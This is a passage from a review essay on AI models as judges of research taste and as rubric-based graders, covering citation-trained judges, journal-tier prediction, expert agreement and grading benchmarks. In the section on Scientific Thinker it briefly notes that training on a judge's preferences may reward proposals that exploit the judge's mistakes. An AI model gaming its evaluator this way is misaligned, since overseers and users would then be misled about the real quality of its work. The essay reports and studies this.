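2. They paired papers from the same narrow subfield and about the same date, because older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations whatever their merit. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This gave them 720,341 pairs, about five in six of them from physics.
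3. For each pair, the model received the two titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out some reasoning and answered A or B.
4. It made eight attempts at each pair. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it named the more-cited paper and 0 if it didn't.
5. Training made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the other seven:

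advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that pair.

The researchers tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps. The papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations, and the less-cited paper had at most half as many as the other. The researchers presented each pair twice, swapping the order, and counted a verdict only if it was correct both times. Tossing a coin for each presentation would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. One small model scored 5.3% before training, presumably because it mostly picked by position.

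The best judge started from an open model called Qwen3-30B. The table gives its scores on this test and on several others.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
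| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained judge beat it by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science. The judge's gain of 13 points over its score before training is more informative. Memory of the papers doesn't explain that gain, because Qwen3-30B came out at the end of July 2025 and training still raised the score from 69.6% to 81.4% on pairs of papers from September to December of that year.

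Nobody told the judge what makes research good, and its reward depended only on the letter it gave as its answer. It also writes out reasons, and in one example it chooses a paper on an optimisation algorithm on the grounds that such algorithms stay useful for longer than methods for making training data. That is a sensible reason, but nothing in training tested whether the judge's reasons were true or whether they produced its answers.

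So nobody has to state the criteria first, contrary to the tacit-judgement argument. But Tong and colleagues couldn't have trained the judge without hundreds of thousands of pairs with answers based on citations, as the measurability argument implies.

### Taste, fashion and visibility

Researchers may cite a paper because it is good, because its subject is fashionable or because they have heard of the people who wrote it. Tong and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with two further tests. In one, the papers in each of 541 pairs came from the same computer scientist, in the same subfield and the same three months. In the other, the papers in each of 245 pairs were matched by topic, using a measure of similarity in meaning. In both tests, training raised the scores of the two models they tried by 8.3 to 11.8 points. The judge has therefore learned more than which people are famous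 and which broad topics are popular.

The results on review scores are harder to interpret. Reviewers score a paper before anyone has had much chance to cite it, so a judge that had learned only about visibility should do badly on this test. But the researchers dropped papers on which reviewers disagreed widely and used only the top and bottom tenth of the rest. The median gap between paired papers was 6.1 points on a 1-to-10 scale. An 88.5% score on such pairs is weak evidence of how well the judge would compare two decent papers, the comparison editors need help with.

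The judge predicted online attention almost as well, which Tong and colleagues say doesn't measure scientific quality. It may have learned what attracts a community's attention, which only partly overlaps with good research.

Time is a further problem. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations one would expect it to receive over its whole future:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

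Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in its first year, c₂(p) is the number in its second, and E is the expected value. For the 2025 papers, however, Tong and colleagues used citation counts from July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old. A valuable paper that was slow to gather citations would count as the loser of its pair, and a judge that recognised its value would lose marks. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers get few citations at first. *TastyBench* was an early attempt to measure research taste by how fast papers gather citations, and its builders also came to suspect that citations were a flawed proxy.

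### Learning from what journals accepted

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations for another reason. Citations build up over years and depend partly on journal prestige and personal connections. An editor deciding on a new idea has none of this information. Gong, Li and Zhou therefore used editors' decisions instead. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and trained models to predict the tier in which an article had appeared. The models received only a short pitch with the research question and the theory behind it, without the methods, results or names.

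In management research, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Random guessing among the four tiers would be right 25% of the time.

| Who predicted the tier, in management | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on past publications | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of the editors | 41.6% |
| Same kind of record, but trained to reason in words first | 40.3% |
| Average individual editor | 36.2% |
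| Average of 11 leading general models, given experts' criteria | 31.1% |

Gong and colleagues call this sort of judgement collective tacit knowledge, which the field as a whole applies even though no single editor can fully state it. It resembles the social kind of tacit knowledge that Harry Collins expected to be hardest for machines. The model learned much of this judgement from 4,479 labelled pitches.

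The models given written criteria scored low, as did the one that reasoned in words, which fits Polanyi's view that rules capture such a skill badly. But 31.1% understates what those general models could do. When Gong and colleagues had them pick the better of two pitches, three were right between 74% and 79% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a trained model. They could often identify the better idea but didn't place the lines between tiers where the field does. Many put nearly everything in the middle or near the top, and six of the 11 never used the lowest tier.

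The comparison with the editors is also somewhat unfair. The journals judged whole articles, with methods and results, while the editors in the study saw only about a paragraph on the idea. The model had been trained on thousands of examples in that same format. A weak idea carried out very well may end up in a top journal, and an editor who called the idea weak would be marked wrong.

Standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the articles from after June 2025, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles put about 50% more pitches in the top tier than belonged there, because competition for places in the best journals had increased. An AI evaluator of research would therefore need a steady supply of new human decisions, as would one trained on maintainers' decisions.

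### How far experts agree with each other

Citations and journal tiers combine many people's decisions, but the individual decisions are surprisingly inconsistent. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers' agreement on the quality of papers was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the editors in their own study, agreement on tiers was 0.047. It was 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses, so the editors shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

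Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, studied the same problem using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They compared pairs of submissions to the same conference, first by Reviewer 1's scores and then by Reviewer 2's. The two comparisons favoured the same paper 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Different people act as Reviewer 1 for different papers, so some of the disagreement arises because one paper had a stricter reviewer than the other.

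This casts doubt on the first step of the tacit-judgement argument, that experienced people recognise quality. In Gong and colleagues' study, neither career stage nor confidence predicted who would be right, and a majority vote of 174 junior researchers did about as well as a majority vote of senior editors. A single expert's verdict on an idea is weak evidence, but pooling verdicts helps, as it did when Goldberg averaged psychologists' ratings.

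Discussion also helps experts agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score project proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose from 53% before the discussions to 68% afterwards, counting only the revised scores in which researchers had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between the two pairs, so the rise isn't explained by people giving way to their partners.

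Some of the disagreements turned out to be about whether a technique would work, while in others one person had misread the proposal. Colleagues changed each other's minds by talking, so at least part of this judgement can be put into words. But their agreement does not show that they were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. The researchers may all have been confident about the wrong ones.

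### How far AI judges agree with experts

Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in the researchers' scores. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the scores on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, but nearly all the models scored close to chance.

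In a much larger comparison, Bao and colleagues had AI models read the puzzle behind a scientist's recent paper and propose hypotheses, then asked that scientist to rate them. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Three AI judges used the same rubric and scale, but their ratings correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 at most on any quality. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the AI judges rated almost everything as fairly good. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores hardly helped. Two of them also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the ones in the scientists' papers, although they weren't told which were which.

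The scientists had their own biases. They preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, and more highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any AI-generated hypothesis, however good they thought it was. The scientists also knew that an AI had written the hypotheses.

AI judges also do poorly in studies of particular qualities. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts compared 50 sets of research questions by how non-obvious they were. Two experts agreed 60% of the time, while an expert and an AI judge agreed as little as 22% of the time. The AI judges may have been rewarding phrases that announce a gap in the literature. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 1,099 real proposals to build a test of soundness, meaning whether the proposed method could answer the question at all. Twelve leading models tended to rate unsound proposals as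 sound.

More recent results are better. In *InsightPro* (November 2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. Averaged over six qualities, the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. The correlation for a weaker model was only 0.43, so agreement seems to rise with the strength of the judge. Soundness was again the exception, and the experts also agreed least with one another about it. The sample is small, and the study was meant to justify using GPT-6 Astra as the judge in the paper's own experiments. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the earlier failures as permanent.

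Training also closes much of the gap. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' preferences. On new pairs of biology hypotheses, its choice matched the scientist's 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for likelihood of being true. The researchers point out that these figures are higher than the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but the reviewers were scoring whole papers, so the comparison doesn't show that the model has better taste than a reviewer. The model predicts scientists' preferences much better than general models given only a rubric.

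Scientific Judge has had one small outside check of this sort. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that Scientific Judge agreed with two human annotators about which proposal would have more impact in 46 of 60 cases. The annotators' choices were also forecasts, and nobody yet knows whether they were right.

Bao and colleagues doubt that matching today's experts should be the goal. Scientists keep revising what they count as novel or worth doing, partly by arguing about it, so an evaluator trained on their current preferences could become more reliable at applying a standard that the field is about to abandon.

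### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues used their judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up. For each paper it wrote eight proposals, and Scientific Judge compared every proposal with every other, 28 comparisons in all. The reward for a proposal was the share of its comparisons that it won:

reward = wins / 7

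As a test, three other AI models voted on whether the trained or the untrained Thinker had the better idea. The trained version won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than any in its training. It won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against three leading models of the time, although it lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than not.

These percentages are weak evidence that the ideas were good. Tong and colleagues also trained a Thinker using an ordinary model with no citation training as the judge. This Thinker beat the untrained version 73.0% of the time. Evenly matched versions would score 50%, so most of the improvement on that test did not require the citation record. The Thinker may partly have learned to write the sort of proposal that language models rate highly. By Goodhart's law, training on a judge's preferences is also likely to reward proposals that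 exploit the judge's mistakes, and a judge that was reliable on published papers may be less reliable on proposals written to score well with it.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. This matters because in earlier research, mentioned in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), experts at first rated AI ideas above human ones, but the advantage shrank once people had tried them.

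### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

Zhong and colleagues compared AI proposals with the research that people went on to publish, rather than asking a judge which ideas were best. They collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, including code generation and automated research. AI agents searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers from the same areas that appeared between January and August 2026.

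They compared the reading behind each proposal and paper by the overlap in what they cited:

overlap = citations in common / all the different works cited by either

If two documents cite 20 works each and share five, the overlap is 5/35, or 0.14. The researchers matched each proposal to the closest human paper, and each human paper to the closest proposal. The final score is high only if the proposals resemble human papers and also cite the human papers' sources.

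To compare ideas, they had a model summarise each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model decided which headings agreed. A match on a heading counts for more if such matches are rare among human papers:

weight = −log₂(share of human papers with a match on that heading)

A heading gets a weight of 1 if half of the papers have a match on it, and a weight of 4 if a sixteenth do. The score for ideas is the weighted share of the human papers' headings that at least one proposal matched.

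Human papers don't often match each other either. When scored against one another, the 2026 papers reached only 11% to 14% on ideas, depending on the area. Zhong and colleagues treat this as the human level. On average, the AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level for cited literature and 18% for ideas, or a raw ideas score of around 2%. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals still left a large gap.

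The agents picked the same problems as people much more often than the same solutions. For example, some large models consist of many "expert" parts, and a computer with little memory loses time fetching the parts it needs. One 2026 paper describes retraining the model to reuse recently used parts. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need next, so that the computer could fetch them early. The second idea isn't obviously worse.

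The human level is also hard to match for agents that could read nothing after 2025. A researcher publishing in August 2026 could read papers from that spring, and people who respond to the same new result tend to produce similar work.

### Agreement is not the same as quality

Zhong and colleagues say that matching a community's choices does not make a proposal good, so they asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. Each document got two reviews. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 100, for the human papers and for all six models.

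| Source | Soundness | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers from 2026 | 49.8 | 70.7 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.8 | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 43.8 | 48.4 | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.5 | 50.8 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39.6 | 58.6 | 35.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5 | 35.9 | 22.5 |

Llama 4 Scout, which has by far the lowest ratings, matched the most human ideas. In the field of machine learning systems, when agents knew only their research area, it scored 4.32% on matching ideas, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.92%. Yet the reviewers thought DeepSeek's proposals were nearly as good as the human papers. Ranking the two models by how well they anticipated the community would therefore wrongly put Llama first. Vague proposals may match more easily because they contain fewer details that could differ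 from a human idea, though Zhong and colleagues did not test this.

Zhong and colleagues do have some evidence that proposals with a human counterpart tend to be better than those without one. Reviewers gave the matched proposals an average of 54.2 for expected success, against 46.6 for the unmatched ones. The team concludes that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas, not opportunities that people had overlooked. But in the overall ratings, both groups scored 11 points below the human papers.

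The reviewers also weren't really blind to the source, since they labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-generated. They read the abstracts too, and a finished paper's abstract often reports that its method worked. This alone could raise the paper's score for expected success.

None of the six models was among the strongest available when the study came out in November 2026, and each model's ratings cover only 16 proposals. So 18% isn't necessarily the limit of what AI can do.

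In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (May 2026) used AI agents to generate 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. Unpublished ideas have no citations, so they gave each one the average citation score of the 20 human papers closest to it in meaning. The AI ideas averaged 0.387, compared with 0.492 for human papers that followed up the same starting literature. On this measure, the AI ideas were in areas of science that attract less interest.

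The measure is very weak, however. When Tang and Yang used it to predict the citations of real papers from their neighbours, the correlation was 0.155, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in rank. They also scored AI ideas by their neighbours but human papers by their own citations. Averaging over neighbours pulls scores towards the middle, so some of the gap may come from the method. Ideas from one of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, showed no gap, with 0.472 against 0.464.

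Their other results are more convincing because they don't depend on citations. The AI ideas were more similar to each other than human papers in the same area were, and closer to their starting papers. About 90% included a method that was not in the starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new research question.

### Experiments with a result

These studies all judge AI proposals by what people or other models think of them, or by their resemblance to human work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead tested proposals by running the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave a model a research problem, such as choosing the best data for training a language model, and let it decide what to try. A separate AI system wrote the code, ran each experiment and reported the results, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. The model then decided what to try next, until it had used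 40 hours on a powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of eight problems.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how little computing a researcher needs to reach a given result:

multiplier = computing the best expert needed / computing the model needed

If the expert took 20 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each problem. Because there were only eight problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, but even at the low end, the model would be faster than the experts.

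This is a much better result for AI than any of the comparisons with human opinion, probably in large part because of the feedback. A researcher in this test finds out within hours whether a hunch was right, which is close to the conditions under which Kahneman and Klein would trust an intuition. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick, easily checked results. Because they chose the problems themselves, their test covers taste in how to attack a problem but not in which problems are worth working on.

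## AI graders working from written rubrics

Experiments and citation counts can settle only some questions. To grade an essay, a legal opinion or medical advice, developers usually write down what a good answer should contain and have a language model check for it. This applies the measurability argument, because people turn the quality they care about into stated criteria before the model grades any work.

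### From a rubric to a mark

*Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, is a typical example. It consists of 1,346 tasks that professionals in fields such as finance, law, medicine and teaching took from their own work, most of them with 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints. Marking an answer takes these steps:

1. An expert writes the task and a reference answer.
2. A language model drafts a rubric from them. An expert then turns the draft into a list of checkpoints, each of which an answer either meets or doesn't.
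3. The expert gives each checkpoint a weight from 1 to 10, and another expert in the field reviews the list.
4. The AI judge receives the task, the rubric and the answer it has to mark. It also sees another answer to the same task that experts have already marked, with their reasons.
5. The judge gives each checkpoint a 1 or a 0.
6. A program adds up the weights of the checkpoints that the answer met and divides by the total:

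score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is a checkpoint's weight and x is the judge's verdict on it.

One finance task is to compare two defence companies, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Its rubric is shorter than most, with seven checkpoints worth 10 points each and five worth 7, for a total of 105. A report that got every figure right but never explained the differences between the companies or drew a conclusion from them would fail three of the 7-point checkpoints and score 84/105, or 80%. A lender might find such a report nearly useless, but the judge can't lower the score further because an expert has already decided how many points each checkpoint is worth.

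The builders compared the judge with human experts and subtracted the disagreement rate from the agreement rate. The result was 52 percentage points, which would mean 76% agreement if there were no ties. They had left out tasks that depended on subjective preference or had no clear criteria for success, so the figure is weak evidence about questions on which sensible people differ.

This kind of judge also needs the right rubric. In the appendix to *Xpertbench*, the task in the education example is to write a dialogue between Confucius and Socrates about death, but the rubric below it is for a lesson on reading a digital clock. This is presumably a mix-up in the paper, since the same task appears again under humanities. A human examiner would ask for the right rubric, but an AI judge that only applied the checkpoints would fail the dialogue because it doesn't use clocks.

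### When the choice of judge hardly matters

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how much marks depend on the judge once a rubric exists. A powerful model first read papers from three Taiwanese national examinations and extracted the questions, the official answers and any marking criteria. Lin chose 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects and had two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer them at three levels of reasoning effort. Lin then added a blank sheet and a sheet of the official answers to the six sets of model answers. Each model, at each effort level, marked all eight sheets three times, giving 3,456 marks in total.

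The blank sheet scored zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99%. Among the six real sets, the answer being marked accounted for 95.6% of the variation in marks and the choice of judge for only 0.2%. Almost all the rest came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. Some of the 95.6% comes from the questions, since answers to hard questions tend to get low marks from every judge. More reasoning raised Luna's own results from 79.0% to 93.4% but hardly changed the marks it gave to others. Stronger and more expensive judges gave much the same marks as weaker, cheaper ones.

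Lin then took parts of the rubric away for 12 of the questions and measured the judges' agreement with the intraclass correlation:

agreement = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(judges) + V(rest)]

V is the amount of variation from each source. The result is 1 if all the judges agree on the mark for each answer, and close to 0 if the mark depends mainly on who gave it.

| What the judges had, besides the question and the answer to mark | Agreement | Spread of marks between the six writers |
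|---|---|---|
| Official answer and written criteria | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Nothing | 0.628 | 68% |

The last column gives the median spread as a share of the spread under the full rubric, for the five questions on which the answers clearly differed in quality.

Removing the written criteria in this experiment made no measurable difference. The judges relied almost entirely on the official answer, which is less than the title suggests they need. Without it, they became more generous, and their reasoning effort began to matter. They could still mark mathematics questions well because they could solve them. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread fell to about a third.

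Lin concludes that an examination "stores judgment that someone has already exercised". The examiners chose the questions, set the model answers and allotted the marks, so a cheap model only has to apply their decisions. On this view, automated marking still needs experts, but to write the rubric instead of to mark. This agrees with Dawes's finding that experts contributed mainly by choosing the variables, and it explains why the maintainers who built FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task. But a rubric covers only what the examiners foresaw, and some questions, such as whether to leave a secure job, have no official answer to put in it.

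Essays were the exception in Lin's results. Even with a 26-level rubric, the judges marked the six writers' essays within about 4% of one another. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell good prose from average prose. No person marked the essays, so the experiment can't show which is true.

Some evidence suggests that judges also agree outside examinations. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tested how well 11 models could tutor students with challenging behaviour. With the rubrics fixed, three leading judges from different companies agreed at 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They ranked the 11 tutors almost identically.

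A rubric that judges apply consistently may still leave out what experts value most. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 20 teachers rate learning activities from three AI systems on four published criteria. The average totals were 10.05, 9.55 and 9.05 out of 11, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In their written comments, however, the teachers strongly preferred the activities from the top-scoring system, which they described as more creative and readier for the classroom. None of the four criteria covered creativity. The teachers could explain what they liked, so this was not tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

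### Trade-offs that nobody stated

A rubric can list all the right criteria and still not determine which of two answers is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A says that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one of the two. The rubric has four criteria, and an answer scores 1 on each criterion it meets.

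| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | One set of weights | Another set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the first set of weights, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the second, B wins by the same margin. If t is the total weight on the two criteria that A meets, then

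A's lead = t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1

Pan and colleagues hold that a rubric supports a verdict only if the same answer wins under every set of weights the rubric allows. Suppose answer A wins when a weight t is above one half, but the rubric doesn't specify t. If a judge names a winner without stating what it assumes about t, they call this "silent value completion".

Checking the judge against people may not reveal that it is applying a priority the rubric doesn't state. Suppose the developers compare its choices with those of students hurrying to lectures, and both pick B, the shorter answer. They agree perfectly, although the rubric didn't require either to put brevity first. If a college then uses the same judge and rubric for an open day, the judge may still pick B for visitors who would rather hear their options.

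To see how often judges do this, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria, including correctness and brevity. The researchers told the judges to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise, they had to call the comparison undecided. They could not use weights or majority votes.

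Six fairly small models, working without step-by-step reasoning, received the exact results on each criterion. They made no mistakes where one answer was clearly better or the two were equal. But in the 1,345 comparisons where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. In 577 cases a model kept its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and every time it had chosen the answer that met more criteria, even though the instructions prohibited deciding by majority vote.

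With reasoning switched on, the models that the researchers tested broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. Reasoning can't supply a missing rule, though. When GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, read the answers themselves and had no rule about trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts. In 119 of those it gave no reason for putting one criterion above another. Given the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of the 400. (The required answer format changed along with the instructions, which may explain part of the difference.)

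People differ in how they read the criteria, as well as in how they weigh them. Pan and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall quality. When they applied their strict rule to a person's own ratings on the three criteria, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When they used the other three people's average ratings instead, the number rose to 780 (28.8%). The 0.6% may make the rule look better than it is, since someone who already prefers an answer may rate it higher on everything. But the rise to 28.8% shows that a judge can apply the rule perfectly and still reach a verdict that the person it is meant to serve would reject.

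In other data the criteria conflict less often. In HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons on four criteria, the strict rule decided 78% of cases without any trade-off. The researchers then specified that each criterion should carry between 20% and 40% of the weight, which decided another 2.5%. These extra verdicts contradicted people's overall choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the strict rule's verdicts, but the weights were explicit, so anyone who disagreed could see which assumption to dispute. The researchers who helped Denver choose its police bullets were similarly open about giving three properties equal weight.

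### Words that the judge has to interpret

Rubrics also leave the meaning of some words open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous words from vague ones. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a rubric can specify which. "Tall" has one meaning but is vague, because there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, so even a careful definition leaves borderline cases. A judge that has to answer yes or no must choose a meaning for an ambiguous word and decide the borderline cases of a vague one, and its verdict then looks as if it followed from the rubric.

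Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss, as one example, a rubric that OpenAI wrote for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. It relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. They also discuss an experiment in which several AI judges applied principles that Anthropic had written for its models, and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. The experimenters wanted to refine the principles until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think agreement might be worse, because it would hide that reasonable people disagree.

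Human examiners also decide what vague terms mean, often without saying so. The paper responds that courts and other institutions have identifiable people who give reasons and whose decisions others can appeal. This is a good reason to keep such people involved, but the paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how often the problem does harm. One remedy it describes is to have a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy to each case and, when the verdicts differ, send the case to the people who wrote the policy.

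An AI grader's verdict can also be predictable from the wording of the criterion, without seeing the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) studied HealthBench, a benchmark for which doctors wrote criteria for medical chatbots' answers. A small language model judged whether answers met each criterion, and the researchers trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the criterion's text alone. The classifier scored 80% to 88% on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, where guessing scores 50%.

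This could have a harmless explanation, since some criteria are harder to meet than others, and an experienced teacher can often predict which exam questions pupils will fail. To check, the researchers had another model write two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of the pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8%. In another test, they kept each answer but reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. The judge changed its verdict only 17% of the time for one model's answers and 32% for another's.

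The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and current judges would very probably do much better. Some of the test answers may also not have turned out as intended, although the researchers checked them by hand. Still, the test takes few resources, and anyone who plans to rely on an AI judge could run it first.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The agreement Lin found between judges would be stronger evidence if the judges tended to make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models, which reason in words before giving a verdict, with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. Both kinds judged material that people had already rated, such as learners' essays and chatbot replies.

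The researchers picked out 84 verdicts on which a decision model called Jev was very confident but disagreed with the human rating. Three language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a decision model from another company, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A second opinion from another AI judge is therefore worth less than it seems, and pooling several judges' verdicts did not reliably beat the best single judge. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) likewise found that models grading programming assignments agreed well with one another but only moderately with teachers.

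"Wrong" here means different from the human rating, and the human raters often disagreed with one another. Several people had rated the item in 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they all agreed in only ten of those cases. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters also followed conventions that the rubrics left out. On the learners' essays, the raters used the top two levels for 36.3% of their ratings, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models used them for more than 4.2%. The raters may have known what to reasonably expect of a learner, while the machines may have applied the descriptions literally. That would be a good example of tacit knowledge. But the Decider matched the raters on these essays about as often as they matched one another, so a machine can evidently learn such conventions. The researchers can't explain why it did so well.

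AI judges have had more trouble marking long university essays than Lin's exam questions. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement with human markers depended on the model, the instructions and the university, and that no combination worked best everywhere. All the models marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. According to *AI in university assessment*, from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, AI and human markers chose the same degree band between 35% and 63% of the time, and the AI marks depended too much on length and vocabulary. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a study in which ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays on seven criteria and gave higher marks than people on average. AI judges probably did better on Lin's questions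 because most of them had an official answer to compare with, which essays usually lack.

Some of this disagreement comes from the human markers. In the six sets of ratings where Rao and Callison-Burch could check, a rater chose the same level as the average of the other raters only 51% to 73% of the time. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-as-Judge in Education* that even with a detailed rubric, different markers give the same work different marks, and so does the same marker on different occasions. Human inconsistency is partly random, so averaging several markers removes much of it, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists. But averaging AI judges does not remove a mistake they all share.

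Xu and colleagues also found some evidence that criteria are not the best way to teach a machine to mark. They built a system for Australian students that derives criteria from the official syllabus and marks answers against them. On 37 questions, GPT-5 came closer to a tutor's marks when it worked from the syllabus and five marked examples instead. The test was small, and its only tutor was short of time and made a few errors. But the result fits the earlier one on journal pitches, where a model learned more from past decisions than other models did from written criteria. Xu and colleagues accept that official documents cover only part of marking, because experienced markers also have a feel for how much evidence is "sufficient", and examination boards adjust their standards together.

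### Ranking work without a rubric

An alternative is to do without criteria. In comparative judgement, a teacher reads two pieces of writing and decides which is better, without having to score either against a list. As *Comparative judgement in education research* explains, researchers collect many such decisions from several teachers and use a statistical model to turn them into a score for each piece. The usual model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every piece a strength s:

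P(A beats B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Suppose teachers compare three essays 15 times per pair. A beats B ten times, B beats C ten times, and A beats C twelve times. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly:

- A against B: 4 / (4 + 2) = 10/15
- B against C: 2 / (2 + 1) = 10/15
- A against C: 4 / (4 + 1) = 12/15

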